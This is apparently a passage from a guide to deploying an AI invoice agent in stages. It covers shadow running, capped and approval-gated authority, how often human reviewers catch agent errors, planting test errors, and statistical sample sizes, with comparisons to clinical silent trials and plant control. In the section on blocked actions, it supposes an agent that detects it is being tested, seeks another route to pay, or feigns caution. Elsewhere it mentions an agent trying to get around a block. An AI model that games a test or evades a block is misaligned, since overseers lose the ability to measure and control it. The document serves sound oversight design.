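Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, call shadow mode the most important discipline in their 90-day plan for a company's first agent. They expect it to reveal missing data, fragile connections and needless questions, which seems right, although their position paper has no field data. They also expect it to reveal how much time staff spend correcting the agent, which is doubtful if staff never see its output.

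There is some evidence that shadow running finds faults that earlier tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the software components of robots, first in isolation and then in shadow mode. Shadow mode revealed an average of 17 further cases per run in which an upgrade had drifted from the rules, and 8 in which it retried actions erratically. The isolated tests had found none of the erratic retries, which depended on live timing. The "live" conditions were probably simulated, though, because the experiment repeated them with different random seeds.

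*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) gives a smaller example from a real system, a tool that checks an agent's output for signs of fabrication. On its first day in shadow mode, the tool raised a false alarm because about ten sources legitimately shared the same star-rating field. The alarm would have recurred every day and made real alarms easy to miss. The developers corrected the rule that day, and the tool then ran for 26 days without an alarm. That record is good evidence that the tool no longer raises false alarms, but weak evidence that it catches fabrications, because the output may not have contained any.

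### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of invoices with the same decision | Both decisions may be wrong, or two different ones may both be fine |
| Errors by the agent and by the clerks | Blind review of all disagreements and a sample of agreements | Reviewers may share the clerks' habits |
| Cases handed over | Share the agent passes to a person, and how many needed it | An agent that hands over everything makes no wrong payments |
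| Missing data | Cases where a clerk had a fact that the agent could not find | The clerk may have known it from memory |
| Time and cost | Minutes and computing cost per invoice | Leaves out the time clerks will later spend on approvals |

Suppose the agent and the clerks agree on 3,640 of a month's 4,000 invoices, or 91%. Reviewers examine the other 360 and find both decisions acceptable in 200 cases, only the agent wrong in 60, only the clerk wrong in 80, and both wrong in 20. The agent has made 80 errors, which is the 2% that the wholesaler allows, and the clerks have made 100.

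The reviewers then check one in ten of the 3,640 invoices on which the agent and the clerks agreed and find three that both got wrong, which suggests about 30 such errors in all. This raises the agent's error rate to about 2.75% and the clerks' to about 3.25%, so the agent is more accurate than the clerks but fails the 2% criterion. The wholesaler may be tempted to relax the criterion, but it would have done better to measure the clerks before setting it.

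### A controller that only recommends

Process engineers have a similar stage for advanced control, called running in open loop. The controller takes in live measurements and calculates valve settings, but operators set the valves. They can treat its settings as recommendations, as they did for six months at Yokkaichi. The plant then gets some of the benefit early, but the operators' choices are no longer an independent comparison. For the same reason, the clerks shouldn't see the agent's decisions during shadow running.

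A predictive controller is easier to test at this stage than an agent, because engineers can check its model of the plant separately. They enter the settings the operators chose, have the model predict the level ten minutes later, and compare the prediction with the sensor reading. This works even if the operators ignore all the controller's recommendations. An invoice agent has no separate model of the suppliers to check in this way.

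Open-loop running also has a weakness that matters for agents. Engineers can judge thousands of single moves but not their combined effect, because the controller starts again from real measurements at every calculation. If each recommended setting is slightly too high, applying them all might overfill the column after an hour. Engineers wouldn't see this in open loop, because the operators' own settings keep the column at the right level.

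### Silent trials in hospitals

The best-documented form of shadow running is the silent trial of clinical AI, in which a model makes predictions about current patients that the staff treating them don't see. In the version described in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the predictions are also kept out of the medical record. The method is still not standardised. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched for research on clinical AI after development and included only 18 studies and reports, in five groups, one of which was silent evaluations. They call the evidence from this phase "conceptually unsettled". Their search left out hospitals' unpublished reports, so the practice is probably more common than the count suggests.

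*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Toronto that found a non-medical fault in a model. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC in the original test was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random case with the condition higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed.

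The main cause of the drop was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team had first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. After retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial with other patients. It still raised more false alarms than in the original test, correctly identifying 54% of the unobstructed kidneys as unobstructed instead of 69%.

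The same thing could easily happen with invoices. The supplier might test its agent on clean PDFs, while the wholesaler's mail system turns attachments into compressed images. If the testers' dummy invoices bypassed that system, nobody would notice the difference until the first live week.

### The sepsis model that hospitals checked late

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The study was retrospective, but a silent trial could have made the same comparison before hospitals adopted the model.

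The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It would have added little to what the staff already did. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference largely to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. An invoice agent could similarly score too high if its supplier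 counted every match with a clerk's past payment as correct.

The table compares the AUROC that Epic reported for each version with what hospitals and outside researchers measured.

| Version | Epic's own figure | Figures from hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.65 pooled over three studies; 0.65–0.84 at four health systems |
| Second, released in 2022 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at the same four health systems |

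The pooled figure of 0.65 comes from *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform at any one hospital.

The second version is clearly better. It learns from each hospital's own data, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and found accuracy in line with Epic's figures. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's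 threshold could miss most cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Even this study may slightly overstate the new version's performance, because that version was already sending alerts when the researchers collected their data, while the old one ran silently. An alert can prompt a clinician to order the cultures and antibiotics that later count as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not rise after the change, so the effect was probably small. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

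A sepsis score is much easier to test silently than an agent is. The score can't affect the patient as long as nobody sees it, and the hospital can later check it against who had sepsis. An agent's actions are meant to change what happens next, but in shadow running they aren't carried out, so testers can't observe what they would have led to.

### Where the record stops being useful

On a Monday, a supplier sends an invoice for ten boxes at $84 each, but the warehouse has recorded only eight. The agent prepares an email asking the supplier for a credit note of $168, and the scaffold blocks it. The clerk phones the warehouse instead, and somebody there finds the other two boxes behind a pallet. On Tuesday the clerk pays the full $840.

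A reviewer can judge everything the agent did up to the email. The agent found the right order, noticed the shortage and did not pay for missing goods, though perhaps it should have asked the warehouse first. Nobody wrote to the supplier, so the clerk's correspondence does not show what would have happened next. The supplier might have sent proof of delivery, or issued the credit note and ended up $168 short. It might also have sent a corrected invoice with a new number, and the agent might have paid both invoices.

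Agents can depart from a recorded run very quickly. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) interrupted coding agents partway through a task, swapped in a different model and let the work continue. After an early swap, the first action differed from the recorded one in 74 to 77% of cases, and only 3 to 8% of the remaining record still applied. When the same model continued, the first action differed in 6 to 35% of cases, depending on the model.

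Gonuguntla also tried to predict the results of the swaps from old logs. The predictions were wrong in all five cases where either the log or the real run contained a success. But there were only five such cases because the models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. The comparison also counted differently worded commands as different even if they did the same thing, which exaggerates the divergence. There are fewer ways to handle an invoice than a coding task, so the wholesaler's agent may take longer to diverge from the clerks.

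Agents that browse websites diverge quickly too. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the option an agent had chosen and ran the agent again. At the next step, its choice matched the original run only 28% of the time.

Long tasks are affected most. If the agent takes the same step as the clerk with probability p each time, and the steps are independent, the record remains valid to the end of an n-step task with probability

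pⁿ

With p = 0.9 and six steps, that is 53%.

Statisticians have a partial remedy called off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one decision-maker would do from records of another's decisions. *AI as an intervention* recommends it for clinical AI alongside silent trials. A common version gives each recorded case the weight

w = ∏ₜ [π_agent(aₜ | sₜ) / π_clerk(aₜ | sₜ)]

Here π_agent is the probability that the agent would take the recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, and π_clerk is the same probability for the clerk. Cases where the clerk acted as the agent would have acted therefore get more weight.

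As Gonuguntla explains, this method becomes unreliable over many steps because the ratios multiply. If the ratio is 2 at each of ten steps, a single case gets a weight of 1,024 and can outweigh the rest. The method also needs records in which the clerks did what the agent would do. If the agent would ask a supplier for a credit note before phoning the warehouse, but no clerk ever does, there are no matching records to reweight.

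*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) concludes that evidence about a changed course of action should come from running it, unless somebody has validated the replay method for that purpose. For the wholesaler, this means reporting two kinds of invoice separately. If the agent would only have scheduled a payment, reviewers can judge the whole case, because scheduling is the agent's last step. If it would first have written to someone, they can judge only the work up to that message. A supplier that claims 96% accuracy in shadow running should say how many cases were of each kind.

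The wholesaler can get a little more from the second kind. Once the clerk has exchanged emails with the supplier, the wholesaler can give the agent that exchange and ask for the next step. This adds decisions to judge, but as in open-loop running, the agent is always responding to a situation that somebody else created, so it never has to deal with the reply to its own badly worded email.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

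Live invoices give the agent little reason to suspect a test, but the way the scaffold blocks its actions might reveal it. If every payment request returns "not permitted in shadow mode", the agent will have good reason to suspect a test by the second attempt. It may also look for another way to pay, or start passing everything to a clerk, which would make it look more cautious than it is.

A false confirmation is more convincing. The payment system normally replies only that it has scheduled a payment for the next day, so the scaffold can easily imitate it. But if the agent keeps notes between invoices, they will include a payment that never went out. When it finds a clerk's payment for the same invoice in the ledger the next morning, it could reasonably report a double payment that doesn't exist.

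The simplest solution is to end the run at the first outward action, before the agent receives any reply. The agent has already committed to a decision by then, and testers could judge little of what follows anyway. But this test leaves out how the agent records its work and what it carries over from one invoice to the next.

### How long to run, and what it costs

Shadow runs have no standard length. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent evaluations of models that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. Koch and Wellbrock's plan allows 25 days for building a prototype and running it in shadow mode, which is probably too short for accounting work. Even if the prototype were ready on the first day, a run from March 2 to March 26 would miss the month-end rush,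 when invoices pile up and clerks take shortcuts.

Two months would be a more sensible minimum for the wholesaler, preferably including a holiday. During holidays, temporary staff at the suppliers send odd invoices and those at the wholesaler make more mistakes, so both sides of the comparison change. Two months will still miss most of the rarest suppliers, since one that bills once a year has only a one-in-six chance of appearing. The wholesaler can test the agent on these suppliers' old invoices in the simulation, or leave their invoices to the clerks at first.

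If the supplier changes the agent's instructions halfway through, the wholesaler shouldn't combine the earlier and later results. The 26 days in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* began only after the developers had corrected the faulty rule, and Kwong and colleagues tested their retrained model on new patients.

The main drawback is double work, because the clerks still process every invoice. In the example above, reviewing 360 disagreements at six minutes each takes 36 hours, and checking 364 agreements at three minutes each takes another 18. Together, this takes about a third of one clerk's month. Computing costs at most $2,000 a month at the agreed limit of $0.50 per invoice. Reviewing should get faster, because many disagreements recur, such as whether to pay on the due date or a day before, and the reviewers need to settle each type only once.

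Shadow running is cheapest for the wholesaler before the agent takes over the routine invoices, because the clerks are still deciding each one themselves. To compare a later version with people, the wholesaler would have to pay someone to do the work by hand.

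## Live work with limited authority

Limited-authority running is the counterpart of hot commissioning in a plant. The bank carries out the agent's payments, and suppliers read the agent's emails. The wholesaler learns for the first time how suppliers answer the agent and what the agent does next. It also learns whether its clerks notice the agent's mistakes. Shadow running can't show this because the clerks don't see the agent's decisions.

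### Ways to limit the first real actions

An owner can limit an agent in several ways, and will usually combine them. Every limit has some drawback and also hides some kind of failure.

| Limit | For the invoice agent | Cost | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | A clerk approves every payment and email | About 200 decisions a day | What happens when nobody corrects the agent |
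| Cap on amount | $500 per payment, $10,000 a day | Clerks still handle most of the money | Errors on large invoices, which tend to be more complicated |
| Small share of cases | One invoice in ten | A slow trial, with two ways of working side by side | Rare suppliers, and the load at month-end |
| Reversible acts only | Draft payments and internal notes that a clerk can change | Most of the savings | How the agent handles the acts that matter most |
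| Delayed execution | Payments wait until the next day, emails for an hour | Slower replies and some missed discounts | Whether anybody used the delay to check |

Live work usually starts with a person approving the agent's actions. IMDA recommends approval before irreversible actions, including payments and sent messages. But approval helps only if the request shows what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. The wholesaler's clerks should therefore see the supplier, the account, the order and the delivery record side by side, taken directly from the databases. If the agent writes the summary itself, the summary will repeat any mistake the agent made in reading the delivery note.

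An agent that makes payments needs a cap on the total as well as on each payment, because it can repeat a small mistake hundreds of times. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company described in IMDA's framework, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the whole payroll before each monthly run, and hardware blocks anything above it. However, a cap on the total doesn't catch errors that cancel out, such as overpaying one employee and underpaying another by the same amount.

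When the agent gets only a share of the invoices, software should pick them at random, because clerks would probably give it the easy ones. The wholesaler already holds payments until the next day's run, which leaves time to check them with almost no added delay. But payments go out whether or not anyone has checked them, so the system should record who opened each one.

### Widening authority and withdrawing it

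Koch and Wellbrock propose three stages for smaller companies. The agent first only reads and drafts, then prepares actions for approval, and finally handles standard cases alone and passes on every deviation. They consider matching invoices to orders and deliveries a suitable task, but advise against starting with autonomous high-value payments. They would let an agent handle standard cases only once there are "stable metrics and governance", a condition that an owner still has to define in numbers.

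It should do this before the trial, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets out such a procedure for agents that modify themselves. The owner fixes the margins in advance, tests on fresh cases, and treats some checks as mandatory, so that no score, however good, can make up for failing them. A limited deployment comes before the final commitment. The proposal is theoretical, and Lonkar has not tried it on a real agent, but the same principles would suit the wholesaler:

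| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Pay up to $500 to 20 regular suppliers; a clerk approves every payment and email | At most 2% of proposals are wrong, and clerks catch at least 60% of planted errors |
| Delay | Pay up to $2,000 to any supplier on file; a clerk reviews one payment in five before it goes out | At most 2% of payments are wrong, and clerks answer every question within a working day |
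| Full operating boundary | Pay up to $5,000, with the reviews planned for permanent use | The agent meets all the acceptance criteria for a full month, including month-end |

Each stage also needs a minimum number of invoices, which depends on how rare the errors are. In the approval stage, the 2% applies to the agent's proposals before clerks correct them. Otherwise, a poor agent could advance because careful clerks fixed its errors, and in the next stage they check far less of its work.

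Withdrawing authority should take less evidence than granting it. If a payment reaches an unverified account, or the agent tries to get around a block, the agent should return to shadow running the same day. Detecting a slow decline requires a numerical rule. Suppose a second clerk carefully rechecks 200 random decisions a week, and more than eight errors send the agent back one stage. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would fail this check by chance about once a year. If its error rate doubled to 4%, the check would detect the change after two or three weeks on average. A lower threshold would detect it sooner but cause more false alarms.

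Any clerk should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. The operators at Yokkaichi felt they had to ask first, and an accounts clerk will probably be at least as hesitant.

### What the old settings can't undo

Suppose the agent's supplier updates the instructions on a Monday, and the agent starts treating partial deliveries as complete. When a clerk notices on Friday, the agent has overpaid 12 of the wholesaler's suppliers by a total of $3,400 and emailed nine others to accept their price increases. Restoring the old instructions takes a minute, but the money is already in the suppliers' accounts, and the nine others may hold the wholesaler to those emails. Lonkar notes that a rollback restores the configuration but can't reverse what the agent has already done outside it. According to IMDA, an action is also hard to reverse if it creates further obligations, such as a contract.

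The wholesaler therefore needs a second procedure for dealing with what the agent has already done. Somebody uses the records of the bank, the mail server and the databases to list everything the agent has done since Monday. For each item, a named person requests a refund, sends a correction or decides to leave it alone. The list includes the agent's own notes, which may still describe the short deliveries as complete.

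*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests measuring unrecoverable effects and their cost. If the suppliers return $2,900, the loss is $500 plus the clerks' time and some goodwill. The largest possible loss is easy to calculate in advance, because it is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. A $10,000 cap and five days give $50,000. Faster detection reduces this amount as effectively as a lower cap.

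### How well people catch an agent's errors

Approval protects the wholesaler only if clerks reject wrong payments, so the trial also tests the clerks. Recent experiments on this kind of checking are not encouraging.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether people approving a coding agent's requests would stop dangerous commands. According to a summary by the website Hyrax, they stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it was making that checker the default at the time. Testers may also be less careful than people guarding their own files. Still, a clerk with 200 approvals a day would handle three-quarters of them after the fiftieth, when people in the test stopped only about 5% of dangerous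 commands.

Other studies have found higher catch rates, though in easier conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults, or 39%. They knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and with only six tasks each, they had little time to get bored. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault. Asking the clerks whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test.

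Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Seeing a failure may also have helped participants for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a fault the checks had revealed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

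Trust in agents probably grows over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's period to 36.8% in the second, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals and perhaps fewer comments. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that scrutiny can fade like this long before a failure reveals it.

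A better display may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*). Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error. In an earlier round, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

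### Sixty percent of four errors

The wholesaler's agent handles about 200 invoices a working day. If 2% of its proposals are wrong and clerks catch 60% of those, the number of errors that get through each day is

200 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.6

If the clerks caught 60% of the errors, 32 a month would get through, compared with 80 without any review. Given the experiments, 60% is a fairly hopeful assumption. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues found, 49 would get through, and at Anthropic's 13.6%, 69 would. At two minutes per approval, the clerks would spend almost seven hours a day on approvals.

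More approvals can even make the result worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine request uses up attention needed for dangerous ones, so the safest policy is to send people only some of the agent's actions. Suppose the clerks review only the 40 riskiest payments a day, which contain three of the four errors, and catch 80% of those errors because they have more time for each payment. They again stop 2.4 errors a day, with a fifth of the approvals. The wholesaler can measure whether the software picks out the risky payments that well and whether the clerks improve that much.

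### Planting errors

The number of payments that clerks reject is weak evidence of how well they review. IMDA suggests tracking how often and how fast people overrule the agent, because a low rate or quick answers may mean that they approve without checking. But a perfect reviewer of this agent would reject only 2% of its proposals. Similarly, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and most of those requests are probably harmless.

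Planting known errors measures more directly how often the clerks catch them. Each day, somebody outside the team could add two false requests to the queue, such as a payment for ten boxes when eight arrived. The payment system would keep a list of their reference numbers and refuse to pay them, whatever the clerk decides. After 50 working days, the clerks will have seen 100 false requests. If they stopped 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 69%.

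A planted error should count as caught only if the clerk stops the payment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but seldom changed their own ratings. They caught 55% of the large errors and 29% of the small ones, so the wholesaler should plant both sizes.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that testers have to count false alarms too, since a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. They use a standard measure of how well a person tells good cases from bad:

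d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, with 50% at zero. A clerk who catches 60% of errors and wrongly stops 5% of good payments has a d′ of 1.9. One who catches 80% but wrongly stops 40% has a d′ of 1.1. The second clerk catches more errors, but mostly by stopping more payments overall.

Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but it would probably make the clerks look better than they are, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those images. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because a vote helps only if each voter is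 right more often than not.

The wholesaler should therefore let any one reviewer block a payment. If three clerks review each payment and each independently catches 40% of errors, requiring a majority to block would stop 35% of errors, while letting any one clerk block would stop 78%. Real clerks will miss many of the same errors, so the actual gain would be smaller. Blocking on one clerk's objection would also cause more false alarms.

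Epping and colleagues also found a way to reduce misses. They studied a platform where people label medical images and are told, for some images, whether their answer was right. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images with feedback showed one, rather than a fifth, even though the share among the other images stayed the same. The clerks could likewise practise on a set of invoices where half are wrong, while the planted errors in their daily work remain rare.

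Finally, catching an error helps only if there is still time to correct it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to the correction. For the wholesaler, the warning, review and correction all have to happen before the next payment run.

### Questions, skills and suppliers

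Someone has to answer the agent's questions. Thirty questions a day at four minutes each take two hours of a clerk's time, which is easy to leave out of the budget. The wholesaler should name a person and a deputy to answer them, and test what happens on a day when both are away. IMDA recommends that a system refuse an action by default when no approver is available. In that case the payment should wait, and the agent shouldn't seek out someone more likely to approve it.

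Staff also need to stay skilled enough to take over. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. Afterwards, doctors working without AI found growths that can turn into cancer in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%, though the patients may have differed between the two periods. In Gan and Gan's numerical model, a better automatic checker raises detection of errors from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. But staff then stop practising, and when the checker fails, they detect 21.5% of errors instead of 75.0%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible.

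Other industries deal with this by requiring practice. An American reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in 90 days. The wholesaler could have each clerk process 20 invoices a week without the agent and run the whole office without it for one day a quarter. It should check how many errors the clerks find on those days, since practice alone doesn't guarantee skill.

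Suppliers may also change their behaviour. A supplier that gets a reply within a minute may start sending daily reminders, or learn which phrases get a payment released. The wholesaler can't prevent this by hiding the agent, because IMDA recommends telling people when they are dealing with one. It can compare the number of emails per invoice and the number of disputed payments with figures from the months before the trial. It should also check whether warehouse staff start relying on the agent to find missing deliveries.

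Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, has employees read outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. This is a sensible precaution against manipulation, but while it is in place, the company can't learn how the agent would handle the messages its employees hold back.

### How organisations introduce agents now

IMDA's framework describes several cases of introducing AI agents into live work. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began with two coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a list of approved connections. In May 2026 it was starting to extend access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. It also let users run some commands in a protected environment without approval, because constant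 requests were tiring the people who had to answer them.

Tencent's coding agent may read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval of a command can be permanent within a project, although a suspicious variation of the command requires new approval. The agent explains complicated commands in plain language.

The software company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

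Dayos counts its automatic group as fully reversible, which seems too optimistic. The group includes requests for access, and if the agent gives an impostor access, withdrawing it the next day won't undo the copying of any files. None of these three accounts reports what share of errors the human reviewers catch, so they show how careful organisations arrange approval but not how well it works.

Surveys suggest that human review remains common but not universal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 32% of respondents with autonomous agents already allowed some changes to live systems based on automatic tests alone, and another 24% were working towards it. The combined share had fallen from 75% in July to 56%, while the share expecting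 to keep human review had risen from 20% to 42%.

Opinion probably didn't move that far in a month, since the two surveys had different respondents, and more of those in August had the final say on buying AI. But among respondents with the final say, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes still fell from 88% to 61%, so the larger share of decision-makers in August doesn't fully explain the difference.

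### Whether a slow trial is realistic

Approval can slow an agent so much that the trial no longer resembles later use. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time before a reviewer responded rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. If the invoice agent's email waits that long, the warehouse may have found the missing boxes before the email goes out. The delay then causes mistakes that would not happen in later use. The trial also misses mistakes that could happen without approval, such as an agent sending 50 wrong emails before anybody has read the first. Anthropic reports that business users who let its automatic checker replace manual approval produce about 25% more code changes. Those users chose to switch, so they may have been more productive anyway, but some gain from switching is likely.

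The objection is a good reason to continue testing beyond the approval stage, but a weaker reason to skip that stage. The approval stage still measures the quality of the agent's proposals and the share of errors the clerks catch, and neither depends much on speed. Delaying a payment until the afternoon doesn't change whether it is correct. If the wholesaler intends to keep approving every payment permanently, the slow trial also reflects how the agent will be used in practice.

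The final stage has to match later use as closely as possible, including the staffing. If the wholesaler plans to move two clerks to other work once the agent is in place, it should move them before that month begins.

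## How many cases are enough

An agent that gets one invoice in 20 wrong has about an 8% chance of finishing a trial of 50 invoices without a mistake, so a perfect result in such a trial doesn't show that an agent is ready for more authority. The wholesaler therefore has to work out how many invoices it needs to test each of its criteria, and for some criteria the number is impractically large.

### What a faultless run shows

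Suppose an agent gets each invoice wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it handles n invoices without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of being fooled by luck, so they look for the error rate at which a faultless run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

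p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 in n. If an agent processes 300 invoices without a failure, for example, the limit is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the run alone can't show that.

### The 2% criterion

The wholesaler allows wrong outcomes on at most 2% of invoices. Under the exact formula, an agent must process 149 invoices without a wrong outcome to pass, and clerks could check that many in a day. But an agent with a true error rate of 1%, half of what the wholesaler allows, would pass only 22% of the time.

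A longer test can allow a few errors. The number allowed, c, is the largest for which an agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass at most 5% of the time:

Σₖ₌₀ᶜ C(n, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k invoices out of n. The table shows how often agents with different true error rates would pass, and how long the checking takes at three minutes per invoice.

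| Invoices checked | Errors allowed | Pass rate at 2% | Pass rate at 1% | Pass rate at 0.5% | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 4.9% | 22% | 47% | 7.5 hours |
| 500 | 4 | 2.8% | 44% | 89% | 25 hours |
| 2,000 | 29 | 4.2% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 100 hours |

If shadow running suggests an error rate of about 1%, a test of 2,000 invoices is worth the 100 hours. With only 500 invoices, the wholesaler would reject an acceptable agent more often than not. But an agent with a true error rate of 1.5% fails even the longest test more than half the time, although it meets the criterion. The closer an agent's error rate is to the limit, the more cases it takes to show whether the agent meets the criterion.

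The same numbers apply to the criterion that the agent may miss at most 2% of conflicts between orders and invoices, but only invoices with a conflict count. If 100 of these arrive each month, the wholesaler would need five months to collect 500, so it has to plant most of them or take them from old records.

### One payment in 10,000 invoices

The wholesaler allows at most one payment to an unverified account per 10,000 invoices. Showing by trial that an agent meets this limit takes about 30,000 invoices with no such payment, or seven and a half months of work. If one occurs, the trial needs about 47,000 invoices, which take almost a year. An agent that makes one such payment per 20,000 invoices, half the allowed rate, would still fail the 30,000-invoice trial 78% of the time, because that trial allows none.

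Replaying old invoices is faster, but the three months of records contain only 12,000, enough to show a rate below about 1 in 4,000. The wholesaler could generate more invoices artificially. At the agreed limit of $0.50 each, 30,000 would cost at most $15,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that when cheap simulation makes it possible to run enough cases, confidence depends on whether the simulation and the grader are trustworthy. The wholesaler would therefore need to consider whether the 30,000 invented invoices contain the kinds of fraud that real criminals will try.

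### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem, because some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

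Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. For a tester who starts from almost complete ignorance, the probability that a system which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

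t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30,000 faultless invoices, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be faultless is therefore only 50%.

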